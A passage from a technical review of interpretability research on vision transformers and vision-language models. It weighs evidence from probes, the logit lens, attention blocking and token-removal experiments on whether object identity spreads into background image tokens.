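|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 / 3 | 9 / 3.5 | Aligned |
| −2 | 5 / 2.25 | 7.5 / 2 | Inverted |
| −1 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 1.5 | Inverted |
| 100 | 8.06 / 2.505 | 8.01 / 2.51 | Nearly flat |

With $\alpha = -2$, the lawn scores higher than the dog, but "dog" still scores well above "cat" at the dog's own token. With $\alpha = -1$, the dog patch's own evidence cancels out of its token, leaving only evidence from the lawn patches, so the low score does reflect missing evidence. An inverted map looks much the same in both cases.

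The lawn tokens rank "dog" first in all four rows because attention gives every token the same sum, apart from a scale factor that the head removes. The direction of the map depends only on how each token's own evidence combines with that sum, so it does not measure how much information has spread from the object to other tokens.

The proof covers a simple case with one number per patch, one object patch and one attention layer. It also assumes that vectors have more entries than there are classes, which is often not true of real models. The decoded tokens in the toy model do not affect the training loss, but Schaffer and colleagues found that real models keep the same kind of map in last-layer tokens that also have no effect on the loss. The theorem shows that training for accuracy alone does not guarantee an aligned map, but it does not predict which kind of map a given model will develop.

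A high class score on the background is therefore weak evidence of broadcast. It may come from context, as Vilas and colleagues' removal of object tokens suggests it partly does, or from an offset that raises the score of every background token. The evidence is stronger if the correct class drops in rank within the same background tokens when they can no longer attend to the object.

A low score on the object's tokens also doesn't show that they lack its identity. LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP-L/14, whose label maps highlight the background, but removal experiments indicate that most of the information LLaVA uses is in and around the object's tokens.

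### Decoding through the vocabulary

The logit lens multiplies an image token's vector inside the language model by the matrix that normally produces next-word scores, then takes the highest-scoring word. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with large objects, about half as wide and a third as high as the image. At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to the correct class word. The best layer was on average 25.7 out of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5% of positions over 253 photographs.

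Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures above what any single layer could give. Requiring the exact class word lowers them, because a token can describe its patch with different words. For example, tokens on a patterned sweater decoded to "diam" (probably the start of "diamond") and "cross".

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that vocabulary decoding misses much of what image tokens contain. Its method compares an image token with the vectors of words in full sentences, taken from several layers of the language model. Across 15 vision-language models, an AI judge found an average of 68% of image tokens interpretable with this method, compared with 24% with the logit lens. But the judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image, so a lawn token that matched "dog" would count as interpretable. The 68% therefore does not measure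 how often tokens at an object's location correctly identify it.

The logit lens can also return what the language model predicts will come next. In an image of written text, Krojer and colleagues' method matched one token to "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato".

Newer models may be harder to decode this way. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that logit-lens maps often work poorly on models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes this to information spreading from image tokens to text tokens. But attention copies information without deleting it from its source. The paper's other observation seems a better explanation, namely that training rewards correct text and puts little direct pressure on image tokens to decode to the right word.

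Adding a training loss that raises the probability of "cat" on the cat's tokens and lowers it on other tokens sharpens the maps. But like other fine-tuning, it makes the model unsuitable for testing where the original model's information comes from.

A decoded word sometimes plays no part in the model's answer. Neo and colleagues found number words, possibly counts of the objects, in background tokens. Removing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model had probably produced them itself.

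### Pairing a token readout with a causal one

Vilas and colleagues tested whether the image tokens that best identify the class to a probe also matter most to the classifier. They removed tokens in order of how well linear probes identified the class from them, and measured the model's accuracy. The probes often decoded the class better than the model's own head did, but their ranking did not significantly predict which tokens affected accuracy. A ranking based on the head predicted this better. The comparison somewhat favors the head, because its ranking used gradients, which estimate how the class score would change if the class token attended more to each image token.

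A token readout should therefore be paired with a causal measure, using the same photographs and blocking the same attention. If blocking attention from lawn to dog lowers a refitted probe's accuracy on the lawn tokens but leaves the model's answers unchanged, information about the dog's identity reached those tokens, but the model did not need it there. If the answers change but the probe's accuracy does not, the block may have disturbed something other than information about the dog's identity.

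The form of the question also matters. Neo and colleagues asked for a description, asked whether a named object was present, and asked open questions such as "What is on the bed?" A description may leave out an object that the model recognized, and a yes-or-no question supplies the object's name. An open question avoids both problems. For these questions, Neo and colleagues began the model's reply with "It is a" so that the next word had to name the object.

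Jiang describes a more selective intervention than replacing whole tokens. The experimenter fits a probe, deletes the direction it uses, fits another, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. To test whether the model depends on the information, the experimenter deletes all these directions while the model runs and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. In two pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned to track odd and even counts, deleting the probe directions removed 71% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy, while deleting random directions removed less than 3%.

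The method could remove "dog" from the lawn tokens at the encoder's output and leave most of the information about grass in place. Like any intervention after the encoder, it would not show where the dog's identity came from. Complete removal may also be difficult in large models. In Jiang's pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance after 256 deletions, and nonlinear traces can survive even then.

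## Results inside vision encoders

Vilas and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests on ViT-B/32, a 12-layer image classifier with 32-pixel patches. They used photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds object masks to part of ImageNet, and counted the final-layer image tokens whose top-ranked class was correct.

| Intervention | Tokens measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens cannot read one another | All image tokens | 60.73% | 0.12% |
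| Image tokens cannot read the class token | All image tokens | 60.73% | Unchanged |
| Context tokens removed from the input | Object tokens | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Object tokens removed from the input | Context tokens | 56.24% | 38.68% |

### Exchange within the object and beyond it

Blocking all attention between patches shows that the class information in image tokens depends on some exchange between patches, but it does not show whether that exchange must happen within the object or between the object and the rest of the scene. In an image of a dog on a lawn, the lawn tokens would lose the class information whether it came from the dog tokens or from clues combined across the scene.

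With the context removed, object tokens could get information only from one another, directly or through the class token, and 44.70% of them still identified the class. The three intact rates imply that object tokens made up about 29% of all image tokens, if the paper averaged all three in the same way. When attention between patches was blocked, 0.12% of all image tokens still identified the class. Even if all of these lay on an object, they would make up only 0.12%/0.29 ≈ 0.4% of object tokens. Exchange within the object therefore raised the rate from at most 0.4% to 44.70%, and the surroundings added another 27 points. In this classifier, most of the object tokens' information about the class is local in the weaker sense, and almost none is local in the strict sense.

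*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* suggests how an encoder could pool information within an object. Its probe predicts from two tokens whether their patches belong to the same object. The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs in DINOv2-L, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It reached 82.9% in CLIP but only 76.3% in a masked autoencoder. The probe's score is a product of two projected vectors, much like an attention score, and the paper reports that this same-object signal guides attention. An ear token could use such a signal to attend more to the muzzle than to the grass, though it could still attend to both.

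Removing the object's tokens before the first layer affects the remaining tokens, including the class token, in the same way as blocking their attention to the object's tokens in every layer. The drop from 56.24% to 38.68% is therefore also the effect of completely blocking information flow from the object to the background.

With the object's tokens removed, the context tokens kept 69% of their original rate. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the classifier's representation of a class includes its usual surroundings, which is context inference. The 69% may overstate context inference, because with 32-pixel patches a token labelled as context can contain a sizeable piece of the object, and the gap left by the removed tokens has the object's outline. The context tokens' 17.56-point loss is also an uncertain measure of broadcast. It excludes photographs in which broadcast and context were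 each enough on their own, and it includes any harm from having fewer tokens. Painting out the object would have removed the leftover pixels, and removing equal numbers of random tokens would have measured the harm from having fewer tokens.

### The class token as a route into the background

Cutting image tokens off from the class token changed nothing in the classifier, but it had a large effect in DINOv2-L/14, where Ma and colleagues measured the length of the vectors instead of the class they encode. In 100 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, they identified what they call rogue tokens, which are background tokens that receive more attention from the class token in the last layer than any foreground token does.

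The abnormal behavior of these tokens developed in stages. Around layers 13 to 15, they began to attend unusually strongly to the class token, with an average weight that peaked at 0.40. Their norms rose sharply from about layer 17. The class token did not concentrate its attention on them until around layers 18 to 20.

This order fits the idea that attention to the class token causes the high norms, but does not prove it. Ma and colleagues therefore limited how much any patch could attend to the class token in every layer, without limiting the class token's attention to the patches.

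| Maximum weight on the class token | Norm of rogue tokens | Norm of foreground tokens | Norm of other background tokens | Class token's attention to rogue tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523.0 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 288.8 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 0.115 |

The norm of the rogue tokens fell by 76%, in step with the limit. The high norms are unlikely to have moved to other patches, because the average norms of the other groups fell too. The experiment followed the same tokens throughout, so the 76% drop alone could not rule out such a move.

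The small change in the foreground is less informative than it looks, because a limit of 0.3 has no effect on a token that gives the class token a weight of 0.1. The intervention was therefore strongest on the tokens that changed most. Limiting attention to another token that receives a lot of attention would test whether the effect is specific to the class token. Direct attention to the class token also can't be the only cause of the rogue tokens' length, because they were still 2.5 times as long as other background tokens when that attention was completely blocked.

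The effect varied between encoders. In the larger DINOv2-g, the complete block reduced the norm of rogue tokens from 478 to 53, about the norm of ordinary patches. In OpenCLIP-L/14, an open reproduction of CLIP, it reduced the norm only from 109 to 89.

Blocking the class token also improved several kinds of segmentation without any retraining:

| Encoder and task | Unmodified | Class token blocked |
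|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L, finding an object in COCO images | 51.92 | 54.70 |
| DINOv2-g, the same | 46.02 | 55.60 |
| DINOv2-L, separating foreground by the class token's attention | 55.21 | 59.28 |
| DINOv2-g, the same | 47.35 | 59.90 |
| OpenCLIP-L, naming regions in VOC 2012 | 33.35 | 40.51 |
| OpenCLIP-L, naming regions in ADE20K | 3.08 | 3.68 |

Each object-finding score is the percentage of images in which the predicted box fits an object. The other scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, on a scale up to 100.

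None of these tasks measures whether a background token has lost the object's identity. An algorithm can find an object by grouping similar patches without knowing what the object is, and the foreground test uses only where the class token attends. Naming regions comes closest, because it matches each patch to the names of classes. But the VOC 2012 test doesn't score background, so its gain shows that tokens on a dog match "dog" more often, not whether tokens on the lawn match it less often. ADE20K also labels grass and sky, so a lawn token that matched "dog" would count as an error there, but the gain was only 0.6 points, and better labels on the objects themselves could account for it.

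The experiment also allows background tokens to attend directly to object tokens. For example, a lawn token can still attend to the dog tokens, and renormalization may increase how much it receives from them.

Using separate weights for the class token and the patches can also improve segmentation, even when no attention is blocked. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues trained versions of DINOv2-L with separate normalization layers for the two. The average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 65.6, while classification accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Better segmentation after an intervention on the class token is therefore weak evidence that the intervention stopped a leak of object identity.

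### High-norm tokens and registers

A linear classifier can predict an image's class more accurately from a high-norm token than from an ordinary one. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues on more encoders. They trained each classifier on single tokens from 200,000 ImageNet images and counted the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm.

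| Encoder | Class token | High-norm token | Ordinary image token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 81.56% | 68.33% | 50.04% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.77% | 69.48% | 59.22% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.08% | 78.96% | 69.18% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.81% | 57.00% | 55.61% |

DINOv2-S has no true outliers, so its highest-norm tokens are close to ordinary ones in both norm and accuracy. In DINOv2-g, the high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. A classifier correctly identified the image position of 45.48% of ordinary tokens, but only 7.60% of high-norm tokens.

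The accuracy of ordinary tokens matters more for the question of broadcast. A single ordinary token, chosen at random, was enough to identify the class in at least half of the images, so removing the high-norm tokens would still leave plenty of class information. These figures don't show how much of that information is in the background, because the random tokens could also come from the object.

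*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows that the high norms in OpenCLIP-B/16 appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons account for most of the effect. Copying these neurons' strongest activations to any chosen patch and setting them to zero elsewhere moves the high-norm token to that patch. Its usual position on plain background is therefore not essential to its function.

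They could also move it outside the image by adding an extra token, initialized as a vector of zeros, and activating the same neurons there. In DINOv2-L, a linear classifier then identified the ImageNet class from this token with 84.5% accuracy. That matched the accuracy for the original high-norm tokens and came close to the 85.6% for the class token, while a token from the center of the image reached only 73.3%. The added token had no patch, so everything it held about the image must have come through attention, which makes this unusually clean evidence that attention can carry class information. The result does not show where in the image the information originated, because the token could attend to both the object and its surroundings.

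Moving the high norms out of the image tokens left OpenCLIP-B/16's zero-shot accuracy at 71.3%, while switching off the neurons that produce them reduced it by about 20%. The network apparently depends on these activations being present somewhere, so deleting a high-norm token inside an encoder may disrupt later layers as well as remove information about the image.

Trained registers take over the same function, and they matter more in large encoders. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the last attention layer of DINOv2 so that the class token could read either only the patches or only the registers. In the two smaller versions, reading only the patches gave almost the same arrangement of images as the intact class token. In the largest version, reading only the registers gave the closer match. For one photograph,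 the patches' contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the full attention output, so the two were practically unrelated.

Lappe and Giese also explained how these long vectors can carry image-specific information even though they look nearly identical across images. The longest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but a few very large entries dominate that comparison. The normalization before attention shrinks those entries, and later operations can then use the smaller ones, which do vary between images. An experimenter who compares high-norm tokens should therefore apply the model's own normalization first.

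### Spread of meaning or geometry of decoding

Shi and colleagues argue that vision transformers spread the meaning of the foreground into the background because doing so easily satisfies a training objective that concerns only the whole image. They score each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, then check whether the highest-scoring patch falls inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard ViT, 41.5% for a ViT with trained registers, and 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network.

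Shi and colleagues tested whether the network needed the high-scoring patches by masking them in the input image and classifying it again. Masking more than half of all patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, and in ViT-B/16 accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy by up to 60 points. The classifier evidently did not need the pixels under the high-scoring patches, so the resemblance of these tokens to the class token probably came from elsewhere.

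Shi and colleagues argue from the masking result that the network relies on background patches to represent the whole image. The result only partly supports this claim, because it shows that the network can do without the pixels of those patches, but not whether it uses the information that attention later writes into their tokens. If the patches are masked from the start, the network can also store that information elsewhere. Removing the tokens in a late layer, after attention has written the information there, would test whether the network uses it.

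They also trained small vision transformers in which tokens could read only a local window of 4 by 4 patches:

| Layers with windows | Highest-scoring patch inside the box | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 52.1% | 71.7% |
| All | 59.8% | 63.9% |

This is consistent with the idea that long-range attention spreads foreground information. But the windows also prevent distant parts of a large object from attending to each other, and nearby background patches can still attend to the object. Each row also comes from a separately trained network, which may have learned different features. The network with windows everywhere classified images worse, so its class token may have held less class information for any patch to resemble.

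Larger patches had a similar effect. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels raised the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch was inside the box from 44% to 52%, and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a smaller share of background tokens. A larger patch near the edge of an object is also more likely to contain part of the object, which could raise the score without any change in how information spreads.

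The rival explanation is that high background scores reflect how a readout combines a token's own content with what it has received. Schaffer and colleagues proved that networks with identical outputs can give either the object or the background the higher scores. Cosine similarity to the class token has the same weakness. In DINOv2-L, Marouani and colleagues found that attention makes the patches and class token more similar, and that the normalization before the next attention step makes them dissimilar again. In some encoders the similarity becomes negative. A patch's score can therefore change greatly between two points in the same layer, although normalization moves no information between tokens.

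*TraceCLIP* (2026) provides evidence of this kind from CLIP-B/16. The method decodes what each patch contributes to the class token instead of decoding the final image tokens. Near the last layers, the contributions that most strongly matched an object's name came from patches on the object. Schaffer and colleagues had decoded the patch tokens of the same encoder and found that the object scored above the background in only 2.0% of images. So the class token can receive an object's identity mainly from the object's patches even when a map of the patch tokens highlights the background.

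The results during training also raise doubts about the diffusion account. As the network learned to classify, the highest-scoring patch stayed inside the box in about 42% to 44% of images. Shi and colleagues infer that foreground information spreads from the beginning of training, but the network has little class information to spread at that stage. A low score that early is easier to explain by the geometry of the vectors, or by the area of the boxes, since a randomly chosen patch would also fall outside the box in many images.

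Changing only the class token can shift the scores considerably. Shi and colleagues trained encoders in which each entry of the class token is an average over only the patches whose values for that entry change least under a smoothing filter. In a DINO encoder, this raised the share of highest-scoring patches inside the box from 44.5% to 69.7%. Training with this rule may have reduced the spread of information or taught the patches to store their own content in a form that resembles the class token, and the score cannot distinguish between the two.

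Both explanations are probably partly right. The added token in DINOv2-L shows that attention carries class information to tokens without relevant pixels, and the 17.56-point drop for context tokens in ViT-B/32 suggests that some of it reaches ordinary background tokens. But neither result supports using a background token's score to measure how much object information it received.

### Why the class token matters in one encoder and not in another

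The contrast between ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 may come partly from differences in measurement. Vilas and colleagues averaged over all image tokens, whereas Ma and colleagues followed a small group selected for its extreme behavior. If high-norm tokens made up 2% of an image and all of them lost their class information, the average over all tokens would fall by at most 2 points. A probe can also still identify the object from a token whose norm has fallen by three quarters. Both results could therefore occur in the same encoder.

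Training makes a difference too. OpenCLIP-L/14 and DINOv2-L/14 have the same patch size and nearly the same architecture, but blocking the class token reduced the norm of rogue tokens by 18% in OpenCLIP and 76% in DINOv2. The models were trained on different data and with different objectives, and the comparison does not show which was responsible. OpenCLIP learned to match whole images with captions, while DINOv2's training included predicting the content of hidden patches, which a summary of the whole image might help with. This could explain why DINOv2's patches read the class token so strongly, but no experiment has tested it. The ViT-B/32 classifier only had to predict a label from its class token. That token starts out with no information about the image, so anything a patch could read from it had come from other patches, which the patch could also read directly.

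Model size probably contributes. The norm fell by 89% in DINOv2-g and by 76% in the smaller DINOv2-L, and Lappe and Giese found that registers dominate the output only in the larger versions. But size alone does not determine how an encoder handles global information, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found at least as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

Running both measurements on both encoders would settle much of this. An experimenter could block the class token in each encoder, then train a new probe to identify objects from the background tokens in DINOv2-L and measure the norms in ViT-B/32. If the probe's accuracy in DINOv2-L did not change, the class token would be a cause of high norms, but information about object identity would not need to pass through it to reach the background tokens.

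### Blocking only attention from background to object

No published encoder study appears to have blocked only the direct attention from background tokens to object tokens and then measured whether the background still identifies the object. Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens, which also stops the class token from attending to them, so their method cannot show whether object information reaches the background directly or through other tokens. The mask in *Cloak*, designed for robot control, has the same limitation.

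Two other studies restrict attention between image tokens, but neither does so in an already trained vision encoder. *From Drop-off to Recovery* stopped every image token from attending to the tokens of a chosen class. It applied this block in the language model, after the encoder had already mixed information between patches, and the block also stopped the tokens of that class from attending to one another. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the information that attention carries between patches while a vision transformer is being trained. This shows how a network develops under the restriction, not what an existing network sends through a connection.

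Kumar and Jain name the missing experiment as their next step. They cropped photographs and measured how much each background token changed and how much the information it drew from an object changed. In DINOv2-S without registers, the tenth of tokens whose object information changed most had themselves changed 1.78 times as much, on average, as the tenth whose object information changed least. With registers, the ratio was 2.77. The association almost disappeared when they shuffled the values among tokens at similar distances from the object, so distance could not explain it.

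Still, this is a correlation, and Kumar and Jain selected the strongest of 36 layer combinations for each encoder. One of their predictors also used the token change it was meant to predict, so they treat the strength of the association as an upper limit.

The choice of readout layer would matter in such an experiment. In DINOv2-S without registers, background near an object changed 36% more than distant background at layer 6, but 8% less at layer 12. Part of this pattern reflects position in the image. If the influence of nearby objects fades in later layers, a probe on the last layer could miss a transfer that a probe on a middle layer would detect.

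In ViT-B/32, context tokens identified the class in 56.24% of cases in the intact network and in 38.68% when no object information could reach them by any route. The missing measurement is the rate when only their direct attention to the object is blocked, in every layer. A rate near 56% would mean that relays such as the class token can replace the direct route, while a rate near 39% would mean that they cannot.

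## Results of removing object tokens in vision-language models

Neo and colleagues replaced sets of image tokens with their average vector at the language model's input and counted how many answers changed from correct to incorrect. They used descriptions, yes-or-no questions and open questions to test LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Phi, a similar model built on the smaller language model Phi-3.

### Small objects in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Phi

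The table gives the percentage of originally correct identifications that each replacement destroyed. The token counts are averages for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes-or-no answers.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5: description | Yes or no | Open question | LLaVA-Phi: description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 |
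| Object and one ring of neighbors (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
| Object and two rings (60) | 76.9 | 64.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 100 |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Random tokens (60) | 7.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Random tokens (250) | 24.4 | 0 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |

Replacing the dozen or so tokens on the object reduced identification more in every test than replacing 250 random tokens, or 43% of the image. The tokens that integrated gradients ranked as most influential were a stronger baseline than random tokens. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, replacing 40 of them eliminated 49% of the identifications, compared with 2% for 40 random tokens.

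The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no answers are uncertain because, as noted earlier, they are consistent with a sample of only about 40 images. On that reading, replacing the object and its ring would have lost 28 of 39 identifications (95% interval 56 to 84%), and replacing the gradient-ranked tokens would have lost 19 (34 to 64%). These intervals overlap. A paired comparison might still show a difference, since both replacements used the same photographs, but it can't be made from the published percentages.

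By the same arithmetic, the other tests appear to have used larger samples. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on open questions are consistent with 90 images, and those for the three LLaVA-Phi tests with 1,140, 488 and 53. With 1,140 images, the margin of error on LLaVA-Phi's descriptions is about three points, far smaller than the gap between removing the object's tokens and removing random ones. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the 39 images.

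### A larger test on three models

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* repeated the experiment on 2,248 larger objects. The models had to list the objects in each photograph, choosing from COCO's categories, and the measure was how often the list included the right object.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
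| Object's interior | 55.3% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| Object | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Object and one ring | 11.3% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Object and two rings | 10.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Similar number, ranked by gradients | 44.0% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Similar number, random | 56.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
| High-norm tokens | 59.5% | 65.0% | 83.4% |

The object's tokens made up 8% of the image in the LLaVA models. In InternVL-3.5, they made up 13% of the reduced whole image and 10% of the high-resolution tiles. In the comparison rows for that model, 16% of the tokens were replaced.

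The gradient ranking did worse here than in the smaller study. Replacing the 48% of LLaVA-7B's tokens that it ranked highest left accuracy at 32.3%, while replacing just the object's tokens, 8% of the total, left it at 19.4%, so the ranking evidently missed many of the tokens that mattered.

The random comparison has a small flaw for the LLaVA models, which pad each photograph to a square. A quarter of the tokens for an ordinary 4:3 photograph therefore show only blank bars, and some of the random replacements fall there. This can't explain much of the gap, because replacing a random 48% of the tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's score by only 3.3 points.

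Removing high-norm tokens made no measurable difference in any of the three models. The models therefore do not get the names of objects from these few tokens.

The result also holds on a second collection of photographs, Pascal VOC. Replacing the object's tokens lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 31.4% in LLaVA-7B, from 83.0% to 54.8% in LLaVA-13B and from 97.1% to 52.9% in InternVL-3.5. Replacing randomly chosen tokens changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

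### Redundancy within the object

Replacing only the object's interior, meaning all its tokens except the outermost ring, lowered LLaVA-7B's score by 2.8 points and did not lower LLaVA-13B's. Replacing the edge tokens as well lowered LLaVA-7B's score by another 35.9 points. The model could usually name a dog, for example, from the tokens along its outline, even when the tokens in the middle of its body were replaced.

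Some objects have no interior under this definition. The study included objects as small as 0.4% of the image, and one that touches only a 2 by 2 block of tokens has none left once its outer ring is removed, so the "interior" condition replaced nothing. But even if half the objects had no interior, the average loss among the others would be only 5.6 points.

The result shows that the interior tokens are dispensable while the edge tokens are present. It doesn't show whether the edge tokens are dispensable while the interior tokens are present, because the paper doesn't report replacing only the edge. If that also reduced performance only slightly, either part of the object would be enough alone. If it reduced performance nearly as much as replacing the whole object, the identity information that the model uses would be concentrated at the edge. A fair test would replace equal numbers of edge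 and interior tokens, because the edge covers about 5% of the image and the interior about 3%.

When *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* shuffled the tokens within each object, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline in all three models. Shuffling all the image's tokens raised accuracy by 4.3 points in LLaVA-7B and 1.7 in LLaVA-13B, and lowered it by 2.1 in InternVL-3.5. The language model can therefore name an object even when the object's tokens are out of order.

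One reason could be that many tokens each carry the identity of the whole dog, because the encoder has pooled information within the object. Another could be that the language model recognizes the dog from an unordered collection of parts, such as an ear, a muzzle and a paw. Removing all but one object token, and repeating this with different tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

In another test, the experimenters copied random tokens from inside an object onto the ring of background around it. The models drew larger boxes to match, so they treated the copied tokens as part of the object even in the background. This test concerns location more than identity, but it fits the shuffling result. In both cases, the models relied on what the vectors contained and hardly at all on how the object's parts were arranged. InternVL-3.5 was a partial exception, since shuffling tokens within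 the object reduced its localization score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

### The effect of neighboring tokens

In both studies, models could still identify some objects after the object tokens were replaced, but they failed on many of these when one more ring of tokens around the object was also replaced. This might be because the encoder copies object information into nearby background tokens (short-range broadcast), or because the mask missed some boundary tokens and left part of the object in place until the ring was replaced.

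In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on video models. They counted a token as an object token only if its patch lay entirely inside the object's bounding box, which leaves out more of the edge. If missed boundary tokens were the main cause, the ring should have had its largest effect in this experiment.

Replacing the object's own tokens lowers accuracy by different amounts across the studies, so the table gives the share of the remaining correct answers that were lost when the ring was replaced too. For example, 66.7% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions were still correct after the object's tokens were replaced, and 28.2% were after the ring was also replaced, so replacing the ring removed 58% of the remaining correct descriptions.

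| Study | Average object size | Rule for object tokens | Surviving answers that the ring removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | 12.6 tokens | Patches that contained the object | 42 to 94% |
| *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* | 8% of the image in LLaVA, about 46 tokens | Any overlap with the mask | 29 to 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 354 tokens across the video | Patches entirely inside the box | 13 to 45% |

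The effect was smallest under the mask rule that omits the edge. Object size seems to matter more than the rule, perhaps because a ring around a small object contains more tokens than the object itself. But the comparison is rough, because the models and questions differ and a box around an object includes some background, so its edge isn't the object's edge.

The middle row provides the best evidence that missed tokens are not the full explanation. That study corrected the annotated masks and selected every token with even one object pixel, yet removing the ring still lowered performance by 8 to 16 points. The ring could have contained object pixels only where mask errors remained after the correction. Shadows and reflections, which masks normally exclude, could also have contributed to the drop.

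Neo and colleagues may still have missed some object tokens, because the two object sizes their paper gives don't match, as noted earlier. If the objects covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels of a 336-pixel image, a square object of average size would touch about 14 of LLaVA's patches, close to the reported 12.6 tokens. If they covered 2 to 4% of the image, as the paper also says, a square object of average size would touch about 26. In that case, the mask would have missed around half of the patches containing part of the object, and adding the first ring would have removed most of the missed patches.

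The evidence that object information spreads to nearby tokens is indirect. Kumar and Jain found that background tokens in DINOv2 depend on a nearby object over roughly the width of one patch. In the larger encoder with trained registers, cropping changed tokens near an object more than tokens elsewhere at the same image position. The excess was 27% of the model's average change at 4 to 8 pixels from the object, 12% at 8 to 16 pixels, and near zero beyond 16 pixels.

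That range fits the ablations, in which the first ring usually mattered much more than the second. But LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder has no trained registers, and Kumar and Jain found no such excess in the encoders without them. Even with registers, the excess was weaker at the output end of the encoder, where a language model takes its tokens. Their measure also doesn't test for the object's identity.

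The ring also contains useful context, such as the bed around the object when the question is "What is on the bed?" Losing this context may make it harder for the model to identify which object the question is about. This could be why removing the ring had its largest effect in LLaVA-1.5 on open questions, where the share of lost answers rose from 33% to 87%.

A more specific test would replace the object's tokens with the average vector and the ring's tokens with those from the same positions in the painted-out photograph. If boundary tokens count as part of the object and the inpainting leaves the shadow in place, the ring's pixels are the same in both photographs. Any answers that the model keeps with the original ring tokens but loses with the replacements must then have depended on information that attention brought from the object's region.

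### Answers that survive the removal

In the larger test, the models still named 19 to 33% of the objects after the object tokens were removed. This would suggest that the encoder copied information about these objects into other tokens only if the same models, given the same photographs and prompt, failed to name them after the objects were painted out.

The published figures don't meet that condition. The ablation used the list prompt on the 2,248 filtered objects, but the models' accuracy before any removal was only 58 to 83%, which suggests that the filter used a different prompt or different settings.

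The yes-or-no question probably wasn't the filter either. The paper's supplement reports that the models wrongly answered yes for 56 to 70% of painted-out objects. If these rates cover all 6,403 candidates, at most 30% of them, about 1,920, could have passed for the model with the 70% rate, yet 2,248 passed for all three models. If the rates cover only the objects that passed the filter, they should be zero, because a wrong yes would have excluded the object.

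When given the list prompt and photographs with the object painted out, the models named the missing object in 27 to 45% of cases. They named it less often, in 19 to 33% of cases, after its tokens were removed. If both ranges described the same photographs, guessing from context could account for all the correct answers that remained after removal, without any copying. But the 27 to 45% range may cover all the candidate photographs, including those the filter rejected because the context made the object easy to guess. The rate among photographs that passed the filter could then be much lower.

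Replacing more tokens narrows down where the surviving information could be. In LLaVA-7B, accuracy fell from 19.4% to 11.3% with one ring of surrounding tokens replaced and to 10.6% with two, although the second ring raised the share of replaced tokens from 14% to 21%. The remaining information did not come from the object's immediate surroundings, but it could be context or copies in distant tokens.

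The LLaVA-Phi results limit how important such copies can be, at least for small objects. When the object and two rings were replaced, the model lost 95.5% of its correct yes-or-no answers and every correct answer to the open questions, even though about 90% of the image was still intact. The information left in the background tokens, whether from context or from the object, was almost never enough for this model to still answer correctly.

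With the object's tokens removed, LLaVA-13B still named the object in 54.8% of cases on Pascal VOC, two thirds of its original accuracy. On COCO it kept about half of its original accuracy. Chance may explain the difference. Pascal VOC has 20 categories and COCO has 80, so a model that lists several plausible objects is more likely to include the right one on Pascal VOC. Testing this would require a separate rate for painted-out Pascal VOC photographs, which the supplement doesn't give.

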